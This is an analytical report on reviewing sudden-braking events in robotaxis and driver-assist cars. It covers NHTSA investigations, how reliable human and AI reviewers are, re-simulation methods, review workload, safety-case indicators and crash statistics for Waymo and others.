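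The Honda cases involve AEB, which can brake harder than cruise control. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 278 complaints when the CR-V and Accord case opened, six of them alleging a crash. The agency had 1,294 complaints by the time it upgraded the case in 2024. It had also extended the case to newer cars, which raised the number of vehicles from 1.7 million to almost three million, according to The Truth About Cars' *The NHTSA is Looking Into Unintended Emergency Brake Activation*. Across all its sources, NHTSA counted 47 vehicles with an alleged crash and 93 with an alleged injury.

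Honda replied that some customers might not have understood the braking system and its limitations. Many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or told them the system was working normally. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the same disagreement in the Insight and Passport case, which by then had 475 reports, three of them alleging a crash.

Owners and dealers may both be right about different events. A system might brake for a parked car on the outside of a bend because its designers accepted that error. The dealer could then truthfully call the braking normal, and the owner could truthfully say that nothing was in the way. A short test drive by the dealer is also unlikely to reproduce the same bend, light and traffic.

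In July 2024 the agency asked Honda for the records that might settle the matter. For each complaint, NHTSA (2024) wanted the stored braking event closest to the reported incident, with:

- the speed before and after the braking
- how long the braking lasted and the maximum deceleration that the car commanded
- which system commanded it
- whether Honda judged that the stored event matched the complaint

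It also asked about the location, the speed limit and features such as overpasses and steel plates. Other questions covered the rate of false alarms in Honda's requirements, how the system handles false targets, whether other cars' radars could interfere with it, and whether drivers had to release the accelerator fully before pressing it again would override the brakes. The last question would be important for a driver who was already pressing the accelerator when the car braked.

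This list is useful to a reviewer, but most of the items describe the braking rather than what triggered it. A stored event can confirm that the car braked when the owner said it did, but without images or a record of what the sensors detected, it may not show whether there was a hazard.

Honda gathered its data in August 2024 and supplied the details of individual incidents in files it marked confidential, so outsiders can't check how many stored events matched the complaints. NHTSA doesn't give a cause for the braking in these documents, and it is unclear whether either investigation is still open.

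Honda's figures also show why ratios like Cruise's are hard to compare. Of the 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, 31 alleged a crash, or about one in 42. Cruise had one crash per 763 hard stops, and Tesla had none in 25,900 reports. People are much more likely to write to a regulator after a crash than after a fright, whereas the thresholds applied to Cruise picked up every stop of sufficient force, including stops that bothered no one. The ratios therefore don't show that Honda's false braking is 18 times as dangerous as Cruise's.

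### Robotaxi investigations in 2026

The Tesla case is the main investigation of false braking that NHTSA is known to have closed in 2026. Newer robotaxi cases concern different problems. In May 2026 the agency began investigating Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas, after 16 crashes since the start of December, all of which happened while a person was monitoring the system. Investigators watched video of every crash and saw vehicles merge into other cars, fail to slow behind traffic and hit stationary objects, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury.

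Several of Avride's vehicles seem to have braked too little, so a list of hard stops would have been little help in investigating them. Watching the crashes one at a time showed the agency that the vehicles might be too assertive, a pattern that a table of damage and injuries would not reveal.

A single event can expose a fault across a fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles the following month. It tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, updated its maps and installed interim software, and it believed it could finish the repair without interrupting service. But after videos showed two of its vehicles stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, the company suspended service in Dallas and five other cities.

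In the flood case, one event with no passenger aboard was enough to reveal the fault, as supporters of full review would expect. But Waymo's first measures after finding the fault weren't enough to control it, and members of the public captured the evidence of this on camera.

In September 2026 NHTSA also opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, but it concerns how Tesla certified that the vehicle met federal standards, not sudden braking. Holt (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* that regulators will review the process and data behind that certification.

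### How the faults came to light

Crashes exposed the braking problems at Cruise and Zoox, and drivers' complaints exposed those at Tesla and Honda. None of these cases began because a regulator noticed too many hard stops, but NHTSA received no regular count from any of the companies, so this doesn't prove that counts are useless as a warning. California's monthly reports will be the first real test of whether counts help, if someone at the department studies them.

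Counts and the basic facts of a crash could not have revealed the specific faults at Cruise and Zoox. A crash report might show that a motorcycle hit the back of a robotaxi. Learning that the robotaxi braked because its software mispredicted the motorcycle's path required reconstructing what the software perceived and predicted in particular events. The companies have not said how much of this work people did and how much software did.

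It is harder to tell whether people could have found these faults before anyone was hurt. Cruise and Zoox had recordings of their cars' earlier hard stops, and some of those stops may have shown the same errors with nobody close enough to hit the car. The public documents don't show whether the companies examined those recordings, or whether they had started fixing the faults before NHTSA asked about them. The public record is also bound to understate the value of internal review, because NHTSA has nothing to investigate when a company finds a fault in a harmless stop and fixes it without publicity.

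Tesla's case is the best public evidence that harmless events can reveal a fault before it causes a collision. Thousands of people judged that their cars had braked for nothing, their reports showed a common problem, and Tesla changed its software with no known collision. But those people were in their cars and could see that the road was empty. A robotaxi passenger might be looking at a phone, and a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside. Unless the operator reviews the recording, a false stop that injures nobody may appear only as an entry in a list of hard stops.

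## How accurately people and software sort flagged events

A record of a hard stop is useful only once someone works out why the vehicle braked. Both reviewers and software can get this wrong. Researchers have measured how often they do, but mostly on related tasks rather than on hard stops by robotaxis.

### A review, step by step

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes at 7 m/s² on a quiet street, and the software logs a pedestrian as the trigger. The reviewer first replays the camera, lidar and radar data alongside the software's log, all on the same clock. The trigger marks when the braking began, but the mistake behind it may have happened several seconds earlier, so the reviewer looks back for the last moment when everything was normal. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this search for Volvo's driverless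 mining trucks. Staff often write the fault report after the truck has stopped, and the time they give can be several minutes late.

The reviewer then works out what was in the road. The reviewer should watch the camera footage before reading the software's labels, because someone who has just read "pedestrian" may see one in any dark shape by the kerb. In this case there is only a parked van with a life-size picture of a runner on its back door.

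The reviewer then compares the scene with where the software placed the runner, how it classified him and where it expected him to go. Skipping this step can hide a fault. Betschinske and Peters (2025) warn in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* that reviewers may approve braking for a "ghost object", one the system perceived but that did not exist, because something else in the scene looks dangerous.

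Reviewers need a definition of necessary braking to judge the response. Betschinske and Peters found three in the literature. Braking may be considered necessary if a driver would have wanted it, if a measure of risk was high enough, or if a collision would otherwise have happened. If a child runs towards the road but stops at the kerb, most drivers would want the car to brake, even though it would not have hit the child. A company should choose its definition before the review starts so that reviewers don't mistake disagreements about the definition for disagreements about the event.

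The reviewer can now look for a cause. The picture of the runner suggests a classification error, but the software may also have ignored lidar data showing a flat surface. A theory included in the event report can mislead the reviewer. One of Volvo's trucks stopped at a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop, but on some repeat runs it drove onto it. A setting had switched off the truck's search for impassable ground when the truck briefly went too fast, but the person who reported the problem blamed the speed control. Seegers and colleagues gave the case to a single AI agent, which followed that person's theory and missed the fault. In a second system, an agent that saw only the symptoms found it. In another case, though, only the agent given the theory found the right cause, so discarding such theories would also be a mistake.

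Finally, someone decides whether to close the event, add it to the file on a known fault, change the software, or keep the taxis off certain roads until a fix is ready. After a fix, engineers can run the new software on the recorded sensor data to see whether it would brake again.

### How often reviewers agree

Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both are 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. An alpha above 0.8 counts as strong agreement, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as acceptable.

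The study by Betschinske and Peters comes closest to a braking review. They ran a simple emergency braking program on drone recordings of real traffic and collected the moments when it would have braked. Three people with a background in automotive engineering judged 204 of these events on a five-point scale. All three agreed on whether the braking was right in 73% of cases, with an alpha of 0.697. Most of the disagreements were mild, and camera footage might have helped, since the reviewers saw only boxes moving along a road from above. The researchers had also asked them to flag events in which the outlines of two road users overlapped. There were 38 other events of this kind. Individual reviewers flagged between 50% and 97% of them, and all three missed the same one.

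People agree more about plain facts than about matters of judgment. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled driving images, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.927 on whether there was a stop sign, 0.688 on traffic density and 0.325 on visibility.

People agree much less about causes. Seacrist reports in *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions* that raters of crash recordings agreed on every contributing factor in only 24% of crashes. This measure is strict, because a crash may have several factors and a single difference counts as disagreement. But agreement was little better in the Volvo study, where the task was easier. Two engineers from the team that writes the driving software compared the AI system's explanations of 12 incidents with the known fix. One accepted at least one explanation in nine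 incidents and the other in four, and their alpha was 0.33. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other had rejected, so they seem to have differed mainly in how complete an explanation had to be.

Flagging events in advance removes one source of error, which is failing to spot them. In *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During “Blue-light” Driving*, three raters searched 62 minutes of video from emergency vehicles for critical situations. All three spotted 54.4% of the situations, and two of the three spotted another 19.8%. When all three spotted a situation, they agreed on its type with a kappa of 0.785. Some of the disagreement in spotting situations arose because raters divided long incidents differently, but a reviewer still has an easier job when software has already picked out the right four seconds.

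Training also helps raters agree. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, first asked three raters to grade 76 near-crashes with minimal guidance. They then defined four severity levels based on relative speed, time to collision and the type of conflict, and agreement improved with training and reference sheets. Trained raters still disagree sometimes. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, trained raters judged how well people took over from automation and reached an average kappa of 0.67. Their scores were more than three points apart in six of 66 cases, and they discussed those cases to find out why. A braking review could similarly have two people assess the same sample of events and resolve any disagreements.

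### Knowing the outcome and expecting nothing

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Neal Roese, a psychologist then at the University of Illinois, tested it by having people watch computer animations of real road accidents or read about them with diagrams, according to the British Psychological Society. Only some people learned that the accident ended in a serious crash. The researchers told this group to ignore the ending and estimate how likely a crash had been. That group still gave higher estimates than the others, and the bias was more than twice as strong among people who had seen the full video (The Daily Illini, *UI study finds bias in videos*, 2006).

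Courts have the same problem. In many countries, they may judge defendants only on what the defendants could reasonably have known at the time, according to a review by Vohs (2012), but professional judges don't do this reliably either. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which knowing the outcome biased judges' views of whether someone had been negligent.

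None of these people were reviewing automated vehicles, but the bias could easily affect such reviews. The taxi's stop will look reckless if a car hit it from behind, and may look unnecessary if the child stopped at the kerb. Instructions to ignore the ending don't work well, so it is better to hide it until the reviewer has watched up to the moment the brakes came on and recorded a judgement.

Boredom may be a bigger problem than hindsight. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed five experiments in which drivers watched dashcam clips and said whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in half the clips in one session and 4% in the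 other. Drivers missed hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare, and this held even for the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous. Warning people about the effect beforehand made no difference.

These were ordinary drivers watching for a third of a second, whereas a reviewer can pause and rewind. The effect was also smaller when nobody told the drivers whether they had answered correctly, and a reviewer who wrongly approves a stop seldom finds out. But studies have also found the effect in radiologists and airport security staff, and it is hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people decide faster that a bag contains nothing and become less willing to report a threat.

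A company can estimate how often reviewers miss faults by adding recordings of known faults to the queue without telling them. If reviewers catch only 14 of 20, the company knows roughly how much to trust their approvals.

### Sorting by severity

The simplest software method scores each event and sends the worst ones to people for review. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) scores each simulated encounter by its smallest time to collision. It labels the encounter "near-crash" for times up to 0.5 seconds, "high risk" from 0.5 to 1 second, and "risk" from 1 to 2 seconds.

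Danger scores work for finding real danger but less well for identifying false braking. Needless braking for a distant bag gets a low score, while braking for a wall that does not exist gets a high one because the score relies on the same faulty perception that triggered the braking.

### Re-simulating the event without the braking

When a taxi brakes for a cyclist and nobody is hurt, the recording can't directly show whether the braking prevented a collision. Re-simulation is meant to answer this by replaying the event without the braking.

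Betschinske and Peters use a simple rule to classify braking as necessary or false. They model the vehicle on the path it actually took, but keep its acceleration constant from the moment the system predicted a collision. Other road users move exactly as recorded. The braking counts as necessary if the vehicle's outline touches another road user's within the next few seconds, and as false otherwise.

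Without braking, the taxi travelling at 15 m/s with a cyclist 20 metres ahead would reach her path after 1.3 seconds. If the recording shows her still in the lane then, the outlines touch. If she had left the lane after one second, they don't touch, and the braking counts as false under the rule, although the taxi would have been only five metres from her path as she cleared it. The rule is deliberately strict because its designers preferred to classify some necessary braking as false rather than classify any false braking as necessary.

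The rule classed 36 of the 204 events as necessary and 168 as false. The three reviewers judged the events before seeing the rule's results, and on average their judgements were closer to the rule's than to one another's. For 21 of the 36 "necessary" events, at least one reviewer was neutral or disagreed. In 18 of those, the driver would have avoided the collision by accelerating slightly less or braking slightly harder. The doubtful cases among the "false" events were all close passes. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to check human reviewers but not yet to replace them, which seems right.

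A bigger limitation for driverless taxis is that the rule uses hindsight, so it would mark sound decisions as false, like those in the earlier 2% threshold example.

The assumption that nobody else reacts is also doubtful. The cyclist may have carried on across only because she saw the taxi slow down. Engineers can simulate her reactions, or those of the driver behind, but then the answer depends on how the simulated person is assumed to behave. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a pilot test in which a standard model of a following driver never hit the braking car, because it keeps a very large gap. That model would make needless stops seem harmless to the traffic behind. The researchers therefore varied the drivers from timid to aggressive in their 4,200 main simulations.

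Researchers are also trying to generate the missing video. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines how to predict what the front camera would have recorded if the vehicle had, for example, braked earlier. This could be useful in an investigation. But video strongly increased hindsight bias in Roese's experiment, so a convincing video of a crash that never happened might sway reviewers more than it should.

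### Anomaly detection and AI models

Anomaly detection finds data that differs from normal driving. It can catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, but "normal" changes with every software update. Seegers and colleagues note that detectors trained on ordinary log messages become less accurate when an update introduces new ones, which is a serious drawback for companies that update often. They use anomaly detection for a narrower task, picking out the relevant signals before AI agents examine an incident. This cut the cost per incident by more than half when combined with other changes that stopped the agents from repeating each other's searches.

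Vision-language models, which take in video and answer in words, can analyze the scene itself. In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several on four- to six-second clips from Nexar dashcams. The 198 test clips were split equally among collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. Without special training, the two models in their main comparison identified none of the collisions. After training, the best model correctly classified 86% of all clips, including 70% of the collisions, 92% of the near-collisions and 97% of the normal clips.

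Collisions make up far less than one-third of real traffic. If the model wrongly flags 3% of normal clips, it will produce 30,000 false alarms per million normal clips. The 3% estimate comes from two mistakes in 66 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. The model doesn't yet have a category for hard braking, although Bhat and colleagues plan to add one.

One of their trained models was right 77% of the time when it answered directly but only 63% when it wrote out its reasoning first, which is also a reason to be wary of fluent explanations.

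*Why Braking?* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tries to identify what a vehicle braked for. It turns the movements of nearby objects into text and asks a language model to choose a cause, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing during a right turn. The researchers labelled 700 recordings from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of city driving, and tested four types of cause. The best model found 78% of the real cases, but only 39% of the cases it reported were correct. A rule-based method found 66% of the real cases, and 22% of the cases it reported were correct. Newer models may well do better than these, which date from 2025, but the software would still accept a ghost object as the cause because it doesn't check the list of nearby objects it is given.

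The Volvo system went furthest, aiming to trace each incident to a line of code. Its three best guesses included the faulty file in ten of 12 incidents, compared with eight for a single agent, at a typical cost of $8.69 per incident instead of $0.94. In three incidents it identified the right part of the code, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In eight incidents, both engineers found its timeline good enough to narrow the search to the right area. With so few incidents, all from one company, the difference between the two systems could easily be luck. The results suggest that software like this can already save an investigator time, but a person still has to check its answer.

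### What a screen finds and misses

No public study seems to have measured how well software can pick out the hard stops that reveal a defect. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 flagged events reveal a defect, and the software correctly sends 90% of those to a reviewer but also sends 5% of the rest. The reviewer then gets 18 events that reveal a defect and 499 that don't.

| | Reveals a defect | Does not | Total |
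|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to people | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Discarded | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

At ten minutes an event, people spend 86 hours instead of 1,667. The screen also raises the share of defects among the events reviewers see from 0.2% to 3.5%. That should help reviewers' attention, but 3.5% is still slightly below the 4% at which drivers in the dashcam experiments missed twice as many hazards. If reviewers recognize only 70% of the defects they see, they will find about 13 of the 18.

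The 90% catch rate is optimistic. The best dashcam model caught 70% of collisions and wrongly flagged 3% of normal driving. If the screen performed the same way, it would send people 313 events and miss six of the 20. A company would also struggle to prove that its screen catches 90%. If it tested the screen on 20 known defects and caught 18, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

#### Random checks

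Random checks find problems that the screen's designers did not anticipate. If some kind of event makes up 0.2% of a long stream, the chance that n randomly chosen events include none of that kind is 0.998ⁿ. A random sample of about 1,500 events therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer must also recognize it, so if reviewers recognize only 70% of such events, the sample has to grow to about 2,140 to keep a 95% chance of finding one.

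Random checks are much worse at finding the events that a screen has missed. If people examine 1,500 of the 9,483 discarded events at random, they have only a 29% chance of seeing at least one of the two defects. To have a 95% chance, they would need to examine more than three-quarters of the discarded events.

Finding no defects in the sample would still be consistent with up to 17 missed defects among the discarded events, in which case the screen would have caught barely half of all defects. A company can narrow this range by adding new samples every month, provided that it doesn't change the screen in the meantime.

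### Whether the workload is too great

One person could review the 7,632 hard-braking events in the Cruise investigation in about 1,270 hours, or 32 working weeks, at ten minutes each instead of the 15 assumed earlier. Yet companies often object that human review doesn't scale, and California accepted a similar argument when it designed its braking reports.

People have done far larger reviews when the question was simple. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports that staff checked nearly 6.5 million trip files from SHRP 2, the large US study of everyday driving, to see who was at the wheel. A dozen software triggers then searched the 5.5 million usable files for possible crashes and near-crashes. After people reviewed the results, 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes remained, and staff recorded 75 details about each.

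The time needed grows in proportion to fleet size, but so do the miles and the revenue. The table uses the earlier example of taxis that drive 200 miles a day and make one hard stop per 1,000 miles. It assumes 5% of stops need another eight hours of investigation.

| Weekly work | 1,000 taxis | 10,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stops | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Ten-minute look at every stop | 233 hours | 2,333 hours |
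| Eight-hour investigation of 5% | 560 hours | 5,600 hours |
| Full-time staff for both | 20 | 198 |

If staff time costs $75 an hour, the quick look costs a little over one cent per mile for either fleet and the investigations cost three cents more, which a robotaxi company could afford. An eight-hour investigation of every stop would be much harder to justify because it would take 280 investigators for the smaller fleet and 2,800 for the larger.

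The number of deep investigations doesn't have to grow with the fleet, because all the taxis run the same software and many of the odd stops will have the same few causes. Once engineers understand why the taxis brake for the picture of the runner, the next 50 stops for that picture need only a note in the file. The random sample doesn't have to grow either. If a kind of event makes up 0.2% of hard stops, a random sample of 1,500 stops has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the fleet makes 14,000 stops a week or 140,000. Reviewing that sample takes 250 hours. But for a fault that causes one stop in 100,000, a sample with the same chance would need about 300,000 stops, or 50,000 hours of review.

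## What review adds to the evidence that a driverless fleet is safe

A robotaxi company could afford to have someone review every hard stop. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the reviews add to the company's other evidence of safety, mainly its safety case and crash record.

### Where a reviewed stop fits in a safety case

A safety case is structured like a tree, with a broad claim at the top, such as that the taxis are acceptably safe in a particular city. An argument divides this claim into narrower ones, and the narrowest rest directly on evidence such as test results. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the case can fail because the evidence is weak, because the narrower claims don't add up to the broad one, or because an assumption turns out to be false on the road.

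Reviewing sudden stops mainly helps test the assumptions behind a safety claim. Suppose a company claims that unnecessary braking will cause at most one rear-end collision per 10 million miles. It bases this on the assumptions that its taxis make at most one false stop per 100,000 miles and that at most one in 100 of those stops leads to a collision. Nobody can check either figure without knowing which stops were false.

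A single stop rarely refutes a claim about how often incidents happen. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the example of a company that allows for one incident of some type per 100 million km. When one happens, the company has to check the whole fleet's history to see whether it was the expected one or part of a trend. But if the safety case claims that the software recognizes steam, a single taxi braking hard for steam is enough to refute that claim. Reviews can also reveal situations that nobody considered when writing the case, which is one reason *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends monitoring assumptions after deployment.

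The company decides how much false braking is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600, the US safety standard for autonomous products, lets the creator of the safety case define "safe". One company could therefore allow ten times as many false stops as another, and an outsider would have to judge whether its reasons were good.

### From a false-braking rate to action

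UL 4600 requires companies to monitor their claims with safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and links both to a claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane say that a measurement without a threshold or a claim is only a performance figure. Smooth cornering, for example, pleases passengers but may be unrelated to crashes. Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of collisions, and others are leading, such as the number of times a fail-safe activates unexpectedly. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard.

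The earlier fleet of 1,000 taxis drives 1.4 million miles a week, so the company's assumption allows 14 false stops a week. The count will sometimes be higher by chance, so the company might set its threshold at 24, which a fleet averaging exactly 14 would reach in about one week in 100. If a fault doubled the true rate to 28 a week, the count would have about an 80% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week.

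Nobody would notice this fault from the total number of hard stops. At one hard stop per 1,000 miles, the fleet makes 1,400 a week, and the fault raises this to 1,414, but the total normally varies by several dozen from week to week. Reviewers make the fault detectable by separating the false stops from the rest. Review would be less necessary if false stops made up a tenth of all hard stops, because doubling them would then add 140 to the total.

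The indicator is accurate only if the reviewers judge stops correctly. If they wrongly call 1% of the justified stops false, they add about 14 to the weekly count, and a fleet at the limit will seem to have doubled its false braking. If they miss three false stops in ten, they will count only about 20 of the 28 caused by the real fault, and the count will stay below the threshold. The company therefore has to measure its reviewers' error rates before it chooses a threshold.

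Suppose reviewers count 31 false stops one week. The company might respond as follows:

1. A second reviewer checks the 31 stops without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts.
2. Engineers sort the confirmed stops by place and software version, and find that 17 happened beside steam vents after an update.
3. The company returns to the previous version, or keeps its taxis off those streets if it can't do so quickly.
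4. Engineers correct the software and replay the 17 recordings to see whether it still brakes.
5. The company revises its safety case, which had relied on poor evidence about steam.

Ratiu and colleagues list similar restrictions, from lowering speeds to closing certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. How quickly the company has to act depends on the fleet's size and how much the risk has risen.

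If months pass without a breach, confidence in the claim should grow. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that a purely qualitative safety case can't show this directly, because a breach refutes the claim but a month without one leaves it unchanged. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its indicator is within the threshold, and they suggest looking for losses that occurred without warning from any lower-level indicator. If several collisions followed false stops in a month when the number of false stops was normal, the company should question its assumption that only one false stop in 100 leads to a collision.

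### What crash records prove on their own

If a driverless fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, it has been safer there, whatever faults its software has. Crash statistics can show this without anyone knowing why a taxi braked.

Waymo has the largest public record, with 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company published these results on 24 September. Jang summarizes two earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. The most independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose crash-type results appeared earlier. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less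 often than people* (2026) adds results for injuries and for each city.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed study, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Peer-reviewed study, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human drivers, by type of crash | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians |
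| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer property damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same areas | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human drivers in the same counties, weighted by where the taxis drive | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

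Waymo supplied the figures for the 2025 study. In the insurance comparison, Waymo's advantage over newer cars was almost as large as its advantage over cars of all ages. This is a good answer to the objection that the human figures include many old cars without modern safety features.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on similar streets. The size of the difference in any one city is less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures cover different kinds of crash and different periods, and Waymo adjusts its human figure for the parts of the city where its taxis drive. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

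Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver. The results also apply only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said current data collection "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large expansion.

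Waymo's results also leave out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes some crashes caused by false braking, such as when a taxi brakes for a shadow and the two cars behind it collide with each other.

Front-to-rear crashes have also fallen less than other types. Waymo had 88 with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for human drivers. The totals don't show how many of the 88 followed unnecessary braking.

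An overall reduction in risk can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) give this as a reason to look beyond a comparison with human drivers. A fleet could protect its passengers well and still brake in ways that endanger motorcyclists behind it. Waymo's figures show no sign of this, since its rate of crashes that injured motorcyclists was 82% below the human rate. But braking faults at Cruise and Zoox hurt cyclists and motorcyclists, so a regulator should ask for figures on each group.

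### Rare deaths and frequent updates

Deaths are rare, so an unsafe fleet may not have had one yet. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Driving n miles without a death therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A company that completes California's 50,000 test miles without a crash has shown only that its crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles. IIHS's results imply that human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A company with five times that rate would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a crash.

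US traffic averages a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is below one per 100 million, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death. Each death raises the number of miles required.

| Deaths so far | Highest plausible rate (95% bound) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 million |
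| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05 billion |

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. It counts deaths in its category of crashes causing serious injury or worse. The 95% reduction in those crashes, to about three from an expected 58, is encouraging.

Software changes weaken the inference further. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the four areas where it has operated longest. If it released a new version every month, each would cover about 15 million miles. Even if a version had no deaths, that mileage would only be enough to rule out a death rate above 20 per 100 million miles.

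Waymo combines data from all its software releases, and points out that researchers do the same when they study emergency braking across several manufacturers. The combined data fairly measures the fleet's record so far, but it supports the safety of a new version only if that version is no worse than the old ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next, but those methods also need an assumption about how the change affected safety.

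### What review can add

Reviewers can find causes, as they must have done in some form at Cruise and Zoox. They can also separate false braking from missed hazards, which matters for the statistics. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions about whether to intervene, with two false interventions and two missed ones. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. If a missed hazard is 50 times as harmful as a false stop, four failures could do as much harm as anywhere from four to 200 false stops.

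Missed interventions are usually easier to label than false ones, because what happens next shows whether the monitor should have intervened. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes these labels are correct, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty added by reviewers' disagreements about hard stops.

Review can also give an earlier warning than crashes do. In the steam example, reviewers had an 80% chance of noticing within a week that false stops had doubled. The company's claim allows one collision for every 100 false stops, so the same test based on collisions would take 100 weeks. Review has this advantage only if the collisions have the same cause as the false stops. If the taxis begin to miss pedestrians, reviewing their hard stops may give no warning.

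Finally, past reviews can help test new software. Suppose a company has 1,500 recorded stops that reviewers judged necessary. If a new version brakes in time in all 1,500 replays, the rule of three suggests that it would fail in at most 0.2% of similar situations. Engineers can also replay false stops to check that the new version no longer brakes. The company can run these tests before the new version carries a passenger, whereas crash statistics come only afterwards. But a collection of hard stops contains only hazards that an earlier version reacted to, so the company should add near misses in which its taxis failed to brake.

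### How review can mislead

Engineers who judge their own software may be too lenient, but there is little public evidence of how often this happens. No public study seems to compare a company's verdicts on its own hard stops with an outsider's. Cruise linked fewer crashes to its braking fault than NHTSA did, but the two may have used different definitions. Companies can reply that their engineers understand the recordings best and have good reason to find faults before a crash leads to a recall.

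An outsider can test this by rechecking stops that the company has approved, but a small sample isn't enough. If an auditor rechecks 100 approved stops and finds no mistakes, up to 3% of the approvals could still be wrong. For the fleet in the example, that is about 42 stops a week, three times as many false stops as the safety case allows. If the auditor rechecked 1,000 and found no mistakes, the upper limit would fall to about four a week.

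If a company keeps its findings confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated thoroughly or acted on what it found. SFCTA alleges that companies in California have abused confidentiality claims to hide the effects of ride-hailing and other services. Its letter gives no robotaxi examples, but Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its first written reports to NHTSA. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since recordings show people in the street and engineers may write more frankly in a private report. Those reasons don't apply to the number of stops reviewed, the number judged false or the changes that followed, so companies could publish this information.

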